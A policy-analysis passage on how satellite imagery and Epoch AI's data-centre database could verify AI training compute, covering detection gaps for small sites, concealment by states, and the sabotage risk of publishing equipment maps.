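Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is probably not secret, since Epoch AI concentrates on large American sites that opened in 2024 or later. But Epoch AI warns that the database may miss many data centres below 100 MW. A site of only 45 MW could perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, on the assumptions in the starting estimate. A developer could therefore train a model large enough to fall under California's law at a site that satellite analysts might well overlook.

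Some larger sites are also hard to measure. Amazon's standard data center buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat. A state determined to hide a site could presumably put its cooling equipment under a roof or beside a power station, at some expense.

Splitting a project between small sites makes each one harder to notice but gives analysts more chances to find one. Suppose a state uses five hidden sites, and analysts have an independent 30% chance of finding each. They have an 83% chance of finding at least one, but only about a 0.2% chance of finding all five. They would probably learn that the state had cheated, but not by how much. The state would also have to link the sites well enough to train one model across them, or settle for smaller models.

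Better pictures could help an attacker as well as an inspector. The equipment that Epoch AI uses to identify a data centre, such as chillers and substations, is outdoors and exposed, and damage to it could shut down the chips inside. A public map of this equipment might help a saboteur or a small state without satellites, but it would add little for the United States or China, which have their own. In the Iran war, CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used pictures from American firms, while several news organisations reported that Iran had received imagery from China.

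Delaying publication would not solve this problem for data centres, though Lair thought it might for troops. Soldiers may have moved within two weeks, but a data centre stays in place for years. Its owner also has to clear the land and build in the open for months before the first chip arrives. Washington and Beijing would therefore give each other few new targets if they privately exchanged the locations of their largest data centres, as *The Closing Window* proposes.
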